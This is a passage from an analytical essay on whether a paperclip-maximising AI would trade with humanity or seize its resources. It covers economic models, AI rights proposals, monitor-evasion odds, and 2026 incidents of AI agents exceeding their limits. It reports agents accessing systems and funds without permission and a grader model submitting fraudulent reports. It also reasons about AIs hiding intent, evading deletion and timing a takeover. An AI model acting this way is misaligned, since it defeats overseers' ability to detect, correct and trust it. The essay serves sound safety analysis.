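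Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to the territory of a rival that takes less. The local AI may therefore prefer to "skim", taking little enough each year that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". This market protects a software company better than a zinc mine, which can't move, and it fails if the AIs collude.

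**Taxation.** Thompson then considers a single AI with no rivals. People are trapped, and the AI can take whatever it likes, but what it takes this year affects how much they produce next year. The economist Mancur Olson used this idea to explain why a settled ruler might rob people less than a passing bandit would. Fnargl, the gold-loving alien, wanted a healthy economy for the same reason.

Suppose the AI can seize everything once, for a gain of 100, after which people produce nothing. Or it can tax them 40 a year for ever. With a discount factor of δ, the tax is worth

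40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40/(1 − δ).

This is more than 100 if δ is above 0.6. More generally, let S be the gain from seizing everything now, T the yearly tax, and s the yearly yield after a seizure. The AI prefers to tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The AI compares the discounted loss of next year's output with the extra amount it would get this year by seizing everything. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. It might even promise to limit its taxes if this encouraged people to invest more, giving it more to tax.

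As a safety measure, some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, because such AIs would have less reason to resist shutdown. Thompson objects that if one became powerful anyway, it would have more reason to grab everything at once.

In the last version, the AI deals with people only once, so it has no future taxes to protect. It will take any large surplus of zinc, so people mine only what they need for themselves, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it must extend credit by paying for the zinc before anyone mines it. Thompson borrowed this idea from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

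Suppose the AI could get a payoff of 60 by ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere, or 80 by paying them in advance and waiting for the zinc. It would choose to pay them if its discount factor over the waiting period is at least 60/80, or 0.75. People then deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. The AI would have to pay with something it couldn't easily take back, such as a vaccine.

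Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, requires that people can't credibly punish the AI, that they can't escape it, and that it is short-sighted. But some of the outcomes he counts as avoiding catastrophe are still grim. In one, the AI enslaves people, and he expects a patient AI to give them food, healthcare and education to the extent that this increases what it can get out of them.

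### What the land would yield without people

The maximiser is extremely patient, so Thompson's third condition fails, and people should survive. But this assumes that the AI would still rely on people to produce things after a seizure. In Thompson's model, the AI's yearly yield then falls below the tax because people who keep nothing have no reason to produce much. He doesn't consider an AI that replaces them with something more productive.

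Suppose the AI could cover the same land with machines that yield 500 a year, starting the year after the seizure.

| Discount factor | Tax people for ever | Seize, with no later yield | Seize, then 500 a year from machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 100 | 600 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 850 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 100 | 4,600 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 100 | 49,600 |

Seizure is now the better choice at every discount factor, and its advantage grows as the AI becomes more patient. Patience protects people in Thompson's model only because they are the best long-term use of the land. A very patient AI would hardly care about the one-off gain of 100. It would mainly compare the 40 a year it gets from people with what machines could produce each year, and it would choose the machines if they produced much more than 40.

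The AI could also change its approach over time, taxing people while its machines were still crude and seizing the land once the machines improved.

The argument that an AI would trade on credit has a similar weakness, because the AI could seize a mine instead of paying for zinc that hasn't been mined yet. People could refuse to work the mine, but that would be a threat only if the AI couldn't get the work done another way.

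Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is unclear what they would pay with, since this AI has no use for what they own.

### Comparative advantage

Thompson defends his assumption with the idea of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain trade between countries. Each side does the work for which it gives up least, and both can gain even if one is better at everything. The AI might be better than people at mining zinc, but its computing time might be worth far more if spent on spacecraft or molecular machines. It would then gain by leaving the mining to people.

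Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Time for 10 hotdogs | Time for 15 buns | Total time without trade | Total time with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both foods faster than Sylvania, but both countries save time when Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs.

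In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues that comparative advantage would not save us. He was mainly arguing against the view that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone, a view Benson-Tilsen and Soares also reject. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he doesn't give that amount to everyone who wants it.

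Yudkowsky compares people offering to buy the sunlight to someone trying to sell Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if Arnault valued a biscuit that highly, he wouldn't pay $77 while he could buy one for less elsewhere. Ricardo's calculation also assumes that the workers on both sides survive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work didn't always earn enough to cover their hay, and some were sent to the glue factory. Europeans in the Americas also didn't always gain more by trading with the inhabitants than by taking their land.

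An AI won't pay a person more for a day's work than it would cost to get the work done another way. If a robot can do the work for ten cents' worth of electricity, the AI will pay a person at most ten cents. A person who needs two dollars' worth of food a day may still have a comparative advantage in the job, but will starve on that wage.

In Ricardo's textbook examples of trade, neither country can take the other's raw materials, as a commenter pointed out in a forum discussion called *malthusian competition not as bad as it seems*. Applying these examples to people and AIs treats them as if they lived on separate planets. On a shared planet, the AI can compare what it would gain from a farmer's work with what it would gain from taking the farm.

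The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. At three kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre a day, solar panels that were 20 per cent efficient would collect 1,200 kilowatt-hours a day from that area, or 50 kilowatts of continuous power. By this rough estimate, a person fed from that land would have to be worth more to the AI than 50 kilowatts for it to gain more by trading with them than by taking the land.

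Farming is a very wasteful way to feed people, however. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the needs of all humanity at roughly 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that could make food from electricity might support a worker on about one kilowatt. The worker would then have to produce far less to justify the energy, but still more than a robot using the same power.

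Yudkowsky is right that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone's survival, but he does not show that an AI would always gain more by taking from people than by trading with them. In his example, the AI has already surrounded the Sun with machinery, and it is hard to think of anything people could sell it. An AI that still needed people to repair power lines and run mines would have much more reason to trade.

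### Chips, energy and atoms

Between those two cases, much depends on what the AI is short of. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein illustrate this with an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at every job involved.

If the AI is short of computer chips, it gains by employing people. Guiding a repair robot takes computing time that the AI could use to find prime numbers, whereas people can repair the computers without using any chips. In exchange, it can give them things it has plenty of, such as energy or vaccine designs. Because there are infinitely many primes, the AI always has a better use for its chips than repairs, so it could keep employing people however clever it became.

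If the AI is short of energy, employing people makes no sense, because they need energy to live and the AI could do the same job with less. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very powerful AI would end the shortage, for instance by inventing fusion reactors, and that chips would again be the scarce resource.

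The hope that the AI would trade with people is more reasonable if its goal is finding prime numbers than if its goal is making paperclips. Finding more primes mainly takes computing, while making more paperclips takes metal and energy, however well the AI plans the work. Early on, while it was still designing factories, a paperclip maximiser might well be short of chips and have reason to employ people. Once it had good designs and machines that could copy themselves, it would be short of energy, which people use, and then of atoms, which people are made of.

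### Giving AIs property and contracts

Salib and Goldstein think the law could make trade more attractive to an AI. At present an AI is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the owner if it resisted. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore expects to lose everything whether it behaves well or badly, so threatening to punish it does not deter it.

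They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. For the AI, it means doing whatever permanently stops people from interfering. The exact payoffs are arbitrary.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

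Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking. They both attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each.

One remedy would be to give the AI a right not to be deleted. Suppose that, with this right, an obedient AI got 1,500 when people exploited it and they got 3,500. The AI would obey, since a fight would get it only 1,000, and people would be content, since leaving the AI alone would get them only 3,000. But the arrangement is fragile. If the winner of a one-sided attack got 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to suspect that people would later withdraw the right, because it reduces what they gain from exploiting the AI.

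Salib and Goldstein prefer rights that benefit both sides. They would let an AI make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who damaged it or its property. Companies already have these rights, though not because anyone thinks they are good or conscious. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal as it does other ordinary contracts. No court could enforce a promise not to overthrow humanity, because a successful breach would leave no court to sue in.

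If each small trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. The AI would also have something to lose, so a fine or the loss of its contracts could deter it from misbehaving. Salib and Goldstein would not give it rights to improve itself, to copy itself freely or to keep its affairs completely private, because these rights could quickly upset the balance of power.

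Gans drew almost the opposite lesson from his own model. He thought controlling resources was the key to limiting the harm AIs could do, and he linked this to proposals that AIs should own nothing.

#### How much trade is enough

The figure of 1,667 trades ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only for a patient agent. With a discount factor of δ from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough. With one trade a day, that threshold is about 0.8 a year, which a patient AI would easily meet. Thousands of trades a day would make it even easier to meet.

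A more serious problem is that the game ends when somebody attacks. The winner collects 5,000 and earns nothing afterwards, but an AI that had conquered the world could keep earning from what it had seized. If it earned 2 a round, trade would need more than 5,000 rounds to catch up, and if it earned 3, trade would never catch up. Thompson's tax has the same weakness. Peace is the better choice for an AI only while it gains more from a world with people in it than from one it runs alone.

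The argument also requires that nobody knows when the trading will end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, the AI could attack after it without losing any future trade. People who expected this would have a reason to attack first, which would give the AI a reason to attack even earlier. An AI that could predict when it would stop needing people would know roughly when the last trade would come.

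Even if trade is worth more than conquest, the two sides may still fight, because each does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights would help here too, by showing each side what the other intends.

#### What a war would cost

War destroys resources, which gives both sides another reason to make a deal. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than that.

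The same calculation is less comforting if the AI is likely to win. With a 95 per cent chance of victory, it can expect 76 per cent of all resources from a war, and people can expect 4 per cent. Both sides would still prefer some peaceful division to war, but it might leave people with little more than 4 per cent. If the AI were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, it would have no reason to leave people anything. If they had time, people could make war less rewarding for the AI by preparing to destroy whatever it wanted, as retreating armies have burned their own crops.

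Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence may not apply to an AI, because the traders were all human, needed similar things to live and could not replace their partners with machines.

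#### A well-behaved maximiser

Salib and Goldstein propose rights for AIs that fall between two extremes. A weak AI is no great threat with or without rights, and an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing would have no reason to respect a contract. They think the range in between could include some AIs that are far more capable than people. Contract law would not restrain a maximiser powerful enough to turn the Earth into factories, but that maximiser might have spent years in the middle range before becoming so powerful.

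During those years, it would probably be an excellent business partner. It would pay its bills and keep its contracts, because a good reputation would lead to more paperclips. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights could help an AI grow rich enough to be dangerous. They answer that without rights it would attack at once, so at worst granting them would delay the conflict.

A delay is less valuable if the AI uses it better than people do. An AI might have a better chance of winning after spending twenty years buying mines, power stations and robot factories than if it attacked today. Salib and Goldstein suggest letting it keep its rights only if it doesn't use its wealth to become more able to harm people. This would be hard to police, because a factory that builds mining robots for customers could also build the robots that one day replace human miners.

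## Whether people would notice and stop it

People might work out what a maximiser is doing while it is quietly buying mines and robot factories, and switch it off. The story assumes that they fail to stop it because they notice too late, can't act together, or are by then too weak to succeed. Any one of these is enough for the AI to win.

Bostrom derives all three failures from one premise, a sudden jump to unrivalled power. A rise that took only days would leave no time to negotiate a joint response, and an army that attacked the AI might face weapons that hadn't existed a week earlier. Other accounts explain one of the failures differently. Gans's model assumes that the weak can't form coalitions, and a project that outgrew the rest of the economy could leave everyone else too weak to resist.

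### Days or years

Suppose people need twelve weeks to discover that an AI has done something dangerous and respond. If the AI's rise takes five days, it will be over while they are still investigating the first suspicious act. If it takes two years, they have time for eight such responses, one after another, and if it takes ten years, they have time for 43.

Even if an AI gains power over a long period, people may have little time to stop it once they become alarmed. Suppose its power doubles at a steady rate, people become alarmed when it has a tenth of what it would need to defeat them, and they then need twelve weeks to respond. The AI needs about 3.3 more doublings to reach that level. This takes more than three years if its power doubles every year, but only about fourteen weeks if it doubles every month, which leaves people about two weeks to spare.

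Writers who expected AI to advance suddenly also expected no "warning shot", meaning a public display of an AI's bad goals that doesn't kill everyone. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, associates this view especially with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and argues that it looks weaker now that AI has progressed more slowly and unevenly than they imagined.

A slow rise doesn't make people safe, though. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues for taking the danger seriously, and relies less than some earlier work on a very rapid rise or on one actor dominating the world. People can lose the ability to switch something off while they watch it grow. In the paperclip AI's first year, its owners lose a week's production if they shut it down to investigate. If after ten years it also runs the steelworks and half the power grid, a shutdown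 causes blackouts, and they will want much better evidence before they order one.

### Why destructive AIs tend to get deleted

The pseudonymous forum writer titotal has argued that people will delete destructive maximisers long before one could take over. titotal explicitly assumes that AI progress will be fairly slow and that taking over the world is not trivially easy.

Developers train modern AI by trial and error, adjusting billions of numbers a little at a time and keeping the changes that raise a score. This method finds strategies that work better than similar ones, but it may never find the best one. In titotal's example, an AI that makes red paint finds that it can get more red liquid by cutting off a security guard's arm. Its score rises briefly, but then the staff delete it, so the strategy fails in the long run.

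A more destructive strategy provokes a stronger response. If the AI kills thousands of people, the company closes, and if it kills millions, governments ban that kind of AI. Only an AI that kills everyone ends up with more paint than an obedient one, because nobody is left to respond. titotal calls the region between small, hidden harms and total victory "deletion valley". An AI can't cross it by trial and error, because people delete every version that enters it.

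titotal compares this process to dog breeding, which quickly produces docile animals, and expects its effects to last. By the time an AI could defeat humanity, it would have learned something like a rule against killing more than a few people. That rule is simpler than one with an exception for killing all eight billion.

A maximiser would also be worse at ordinary work. A shop owner who wants an attractive colour for the shopfront would rather hear "light green" after a few days than wait a year for an AI to find a shade 2 per cent more appealing.

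titotal concedes that the same pressure can reward harm that nobody sees. Suppose a hidden crime raises an AI's output by 10 per cent, and people delete the AI if they find out. If p is the chance that they do, the crime pays on average when

1.1 × (1 − p) > 1,

which is true when p is below about 9 per cent. Training would then favour AIs that commit such crimes. People may also reward harm on purpose or look away from it. Two of titotal's examples are a dictator who trains an AI for war and a chief executive who ignores signs that the company's AI is attacking its competitors.

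The concession weakens the argument more than titotal allows. People delete AIs for what they see them do, so they remove impatient maximisers and leave patient ones. titotal expects a maximiser to lose out anyway, because it spends computing time on plotting. But during training it only has to decide to behave well until circumstances change, which takes very little computing time. "Never do anything that would get you deleted" is also a simple rule, and if an AI has benefited from hidden crimes, the rule fits its experience better than a rule against killing. An AI that had learned this rule would be safe only while people could still delete it.

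Companies also replace their AIs often, which makes waiting risky for a maximiser. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of defeating humanity today and would have a 90 per cent chance in five years. If it has an even chance of still running by then, waiting gives it a 45 per cent chance of success (0.5 × 0.9), so it waits. If its owners replace their models every year and it has only a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long, waiting gives it a 4.5 per cent chance, so it acts now. An attempt now would fail nine times out of ten, and people would get a warning. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* allows for such an early attempt by an AI that expects more powerful ones to follow it. The AI has less reason to hurry if it expects its successor to want paperclips too.

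### Where more intelligence might not help

The American political writer Richard Hanania doubts that a superintelligence could take over even if it tried. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, he calls himself a complete novice on AI and describes his confidence as "pretty low".

He argues that extra intelligence brings steeply diminishing returns on most problems. Being cleverer doesn't help with very easy ones, such as multiplying five by five, and hardly helps with very hard ones. He thinks someone with an IQ of 120 would talk more sense about how America could bring democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 80, but he isn't sure that someone with an IQ of 160 would do any better. He also thinks no amount of intelligence could make Xi Jinping resign and dream of playing for the Kansas City Chiefs.

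AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing enormous numbers of games against itself, which works because a simulated game has the same rules as a real one. A simulation of world politics would be only a model that the AI would have to test against the world, and Hanania thinks that would require the control it was trying to gain. Societies also become complicated faster than their populations grow, because a group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A group of three has three pairs, a group of six has 15, and a company of a thousand has 499,500.

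The AI could outwit people at each step without a master plan. Hanania replies that the steps get harder. An AI that can manipulate a few engineers may not be able to take over a state, and one that can take over a state may not be able to take over the world. The longer the AI takes, the more time people have to adapt and to build other AIs to oppose it. He concludes that a maximiser would foresee this and settle for making its employer more efficient.

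That conclusion suits a person better than a maximiser. An agent that would gamble its factory on a one in 10 billion chance of controlling the planet doesn't give up because the odds are poor. It might well work obediently for its employer while it waited for better odds, and the employer couldn't tell whether it was waiting or had settled for the job.

The AI also wouldn't need to win over a leader like Xi if it had better weapons or controlled the electricity. One of Hanania's readers objected that Hanania was picturing a human schemer, when an AI might make discoveries that let it win by force. Seizing a state doesn't take superhuman intelligence, since ordinary army officers have often done it.

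### How success compounds

Hanania's point about the number of steps is harder to dismiss. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice, the chance that all ten do is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). If each has a 99 per cent chance, the chance that all ten do is about 90 per cent.

| Chance that one step escapes notice | All of 10 steps | All of 100 steps | All of 1,000 steps |
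|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

People are likely to discover a long plan even if they pay little attention. Monitors with a one in a hundred chance of noticing each step would still catch a hundred-step plan nearly two times out of three. A short plan is much safer for the AI, which is one reason the sudden jump in ability that Bostrom describes matters so much. An AI that can design a molecular factory might need only a handful of steps that anyone could notice.

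The table treats the steps as independent, but a blind spot in the monitoring would hide all of them. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the monitors can't see this kind of behaviour at all, and that if they can see it, each step has an 80 per cent chance of going unnoticed. The average chance for a single step is still 90 per cent, but the chance that all ten go unnoticed is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 55 per cent instead of 35.

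People who catch one of the AI's steps must also go on to stop the AI. If the engineers blame a strange purchase on a software fault and fix the fault, the AI loses only that purchase and learns what they look for.

### Tests on the way to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people would catch a maximiser early because of how organisations adopt technology. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it.

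"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a system has to prove reliable at less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones, and that an AI that took its orders too literally would fail at that earlier stage. The paper gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

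A deceptive AI might behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine an AI's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and rely on protections outside the AI, such as financial controls and limits on what it can access. They think the danger comes from an AI's power, which people can limit however capable the AI becomes. They also predict that AI won't be much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, Bostrom's isolated AI would have trouble persuading its keepers to let it out.

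Some examples suggest that tests miss a lot. A tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate when its maker tested it, but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because nobody had expected people to talk to it for so long. People did notice both failures once the systems were in use. But a patient maximiser would misbehave only when it had a good chance of winning, and nobody could safely test it under those conditions.

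The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper contends that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users set the pace of adoption. AI companies use their own newest models straight away, so an AI could be doing influential research before it had done any of the lower-level jobs.

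The group agrees that progress will be gradual but argues that gradual progress can still be dangerous. It values outside controls mainly for the early stages, while AI is still close to human ability. It compares these controls to a good password, which stops an ordinary criminal but not a national intelligence service. Intelligence services therefore also worry about whether their own staff are loyal.

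Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case about an AI that blunders as the robot does. Their argument about a patient AI depends on their claim that AI won't improve rapidly. If AI stays near human ability for decades, engineers have time to find ways of detecting deception and to learn from their mistakes. Otherwise, they have to detect deception by an AI that may understand the tests better than they do.

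### Warnings that people ignore

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, give the opposing view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers have to give an AI the right goals before it is powerful enough to kill them. Those goals must then hold once the AI is that powerful, in conditions nobody could test in advance, so passing every earlier test doesn't guarantee that they will.

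They don't expect a clear warning either. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, they write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. A superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could defeat, so any disaster that serves as a warning will probably come from a much weaker system. People could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI in an attack, for example, AI companies might say they urgently needed to build better AI for defence.

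Even a clear warning might not prompt people to act. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 some people thought the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the world largely ignored it. They also point out that research on making viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted after the COVID pandemic, although nobody had ruled out a laboratory leak as the cause.

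Getting used to warning signs from AI has been called the *Lemoine Effect*, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was conscious. People expect an unmistakable warning, but ambiguous ones come first. Companies and governments get used to ignoring those, and then ignore slightly clearer ones.

Understanding why a system failed matters as much as being alarmed by the failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wires and pipes because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

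Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger case that warnings might be unclear than that the AI would win. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists as open questions whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A lack of warning signs would also be ambiguous, since a very capable AI might be hiding an intention to harm people or might have none. Yudkowsky and Soares do think people could respond well to a minor disaster by banning superintelligence, provided that officials had prepared beforehand.

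### What people noticed in 2026

In 2026 AI agents misbehaved outside the laboratory often enough to test some of these claims. According to *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, OpenAI published two candid reports on 20 and 21 July. One described misbehaviour by an internal model for long tasks. OpenAI took the model offline while building new safeguards, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. The other report described models that broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability.

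By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company discovered or disclosed most of them months later. One model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website without permission. Another paid for something with cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the act was ethical, but the model went ahead.

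The models seem to have overstepped their limits to finish tasks that people had given them, and nothing in these cases suggests a secret long-term goal. Their behaviour is closer to that of the models that ran shops ruthlessly in the vending tests than to that of a patient maximiser.

The cases do bear on titotal's argument, which relies on people punishing bad behaviour. An automated grader punished the hospital-data model inconsistently, marking some of its answers wrong and others right. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks the Hugging Face break-in may have had a similar origin. When a scoring program misses a model's cheating, it rewards the model and makes cheating more likely. This is the hidden harm that titotal conceded, at a stage when the AI doesn't need to hide anything deliberately.

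Outsiders sometimes had to discover problems themselves. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The day after the researchers' report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had known of the episode but had not made it public. Less than two weeks later, it published six cases under a new disclosure framework.

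The best-documented delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI research model entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, and OpenAI told the agency responsible twelve weeks later, on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records.

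Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the Medicare breach, in the words of Kobie's headline (2026), and raised it in a speech to the United Nations. The breach did draw a political response, then, though much of his complaint was about the delay. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests a warning needs, among other things, to come early enough to act on and to make a strong impression. This one came early, but few people are frightened by the copying of a set of statistics.

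Records of AI incidents include only what somebody caught, so they can't show how much went unnoticed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases from several companies, warns that there may have been much more severe ones that companies didn't report or didn't catch. The AIs that do the checking can misbehave too. In the most recent case Forlini describes, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

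### What people did about it

Once OpenAI knew about the incidents, it could act on its own. It cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. Slowing the whole industry is harder, because a company that stops alone may only let its competitors overtake it.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers. The letter is good evidence that many people saw a danger and wanted a joint response, but none of the leading laboratories paused.

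A joint response also requires companies to report what they have seen. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI admitting, after the wiki episode became public, that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell the government about the incident. An AI whose power doubled every month would become nearly seven times as powerful in that time.

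## What changes when there are many AI systems

If people couldn't stop a paperclip maximiser, other AIs might. The thought experiment rules this out by making its AI a singleton, with no rivals left. But other AIs could also make things worse, because people might lose control of a world with many AIs even if no AI set out to take over.

### Why Bostrom expected a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, including taxes and who gets which land. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, though he called the question open.

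People have formed ever larger groups, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies, and Bostrom expected the trend to continue. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a world order easier to enforce, although cryptography could make it harder. People might also want a singleton, since it could end arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble for space. A terrible war might increase support for one, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. A breakthrough in AI or molecular manufacturing might also give someone a large enough lead to stop everyone else from catching up.

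Only one of these routes, the breakthrough, leads to anything like the paperclip maximiser. The others could just as easily produce a world government, and Bostrom notes that a singleton can contain many agents with different goals, as a democracy does. Someone could therefore accept his prediction and still doubt that one AI with one goal would rule the world.

### Copies that stop making paperclips

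Even a lone maximiser would need many machines to turn the Earth and other planets into paperclips. If each machine runs its own copy of the software and can build more machines, the machines form a population that can evolve.

Arun argues in *Let's make paperclips!* that the outcome depends on whether a central authority keeps enforcing paperclip production. Without that enforcement, a machine might put slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into paperclips. Another might save metal by making smaller paperclips. Machines that copied themselves more effectively would eventually outnumber the rest, and they would keep making paperclips for a while out of habit, even though it no longer benefited them.

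Suppose a machine that neglects paperclips leaves 1 per cent more copies per generation than a faithful one. After n generations, the ratio of its descendants to the other machines has grown by a factor of 1.01ⁿ. The last column shows the descendants' share of all machines if they began as one in a million.

| Generations | Relative gain | Share of all machines |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5 | 0.00015% |
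| 1,000 | 21,000 | 2% |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 75% |
| 2,000 | 440 million | 99.8% |

This process would be too slow to help anyone on Earth. At one generation a year, the unfaithful machines would take well over a thousand years to become a majority. An industry that doubled every year would use up the Earth's iron in about 40 years, and the unfaithful machines would compete for that iron too.

The 1 per cent advantage might also take a long time to appear, because a patient maximiser builds machinery before it makes paperclips. Until it starts making paperclips, a machine that still has the goal can copy itself as fast as one that has lost it.

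With a central controller, Arun expects something more like a single organism, whose parts cooperate selflessly, like cells in a body. Some machines would still go rogue, as some cells become cancerous. The controller would destroy many of them but might tolerate others if hunting them down used more resources than they took. The survivors could evolve to be just elusive enough to escape.

#### Machines that check each other

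The machines might not need a controller if they could read each other's code, because each could refuse to share energy or spare parts with any machine whose code had changed. Bostrom describes a similar route to a singleton, in which agents follow a moral code that requires them to favour others who follow it. If enough agents adopt this moral code and can monitor each other well, it is in the others' interest to adopt it too.

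Checks wouldn't have to be very good to outweigh a 1 per cent advantage. If the faithful machines have a 2 per cent chance of catching and destroying each rogue in every generation, the ratio of rogues to faithful machines changes by a factor of 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, per generation. After 1,000 generations, that ratio has fallen by a factor of about 28,000. A chance of just under 1 per cent per generation would be enough to cancel the rogues' advantage.

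Comparing two programs shows only whether they differ. Machines that reject every difference can't improve their software. If they allow improvements, they must judge whether the new code keeps the old goal. This is as hard for a population as for a single AI redesigning itself. Identical judges may also make identical mistakes. According to Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness*, when similar agents share a weakness, their failure can look like confirmation because they all confidently reach the same wrong answer.

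Distance makes checking harder still. Machines orbiting stars ten light years apart would wait at least twenty years for a reply, and a rogue colony could grow a great deal in that time. Code-checking could therefore protect a fixed design in one solar system fairly well, but it would protect a goal less well if the machines were constantly being improved and were spread across a galaxy.

### Humanity against a maximiser

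Other AIs might instead have different goals from the start. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers how agents with nothing in common should treat each other. He thinks the usual story about two prisoners is misleading because it asks people to pretend to be completely selfish. Most people care at least a little about the other prisoner, so they look for reasons to cooperate.

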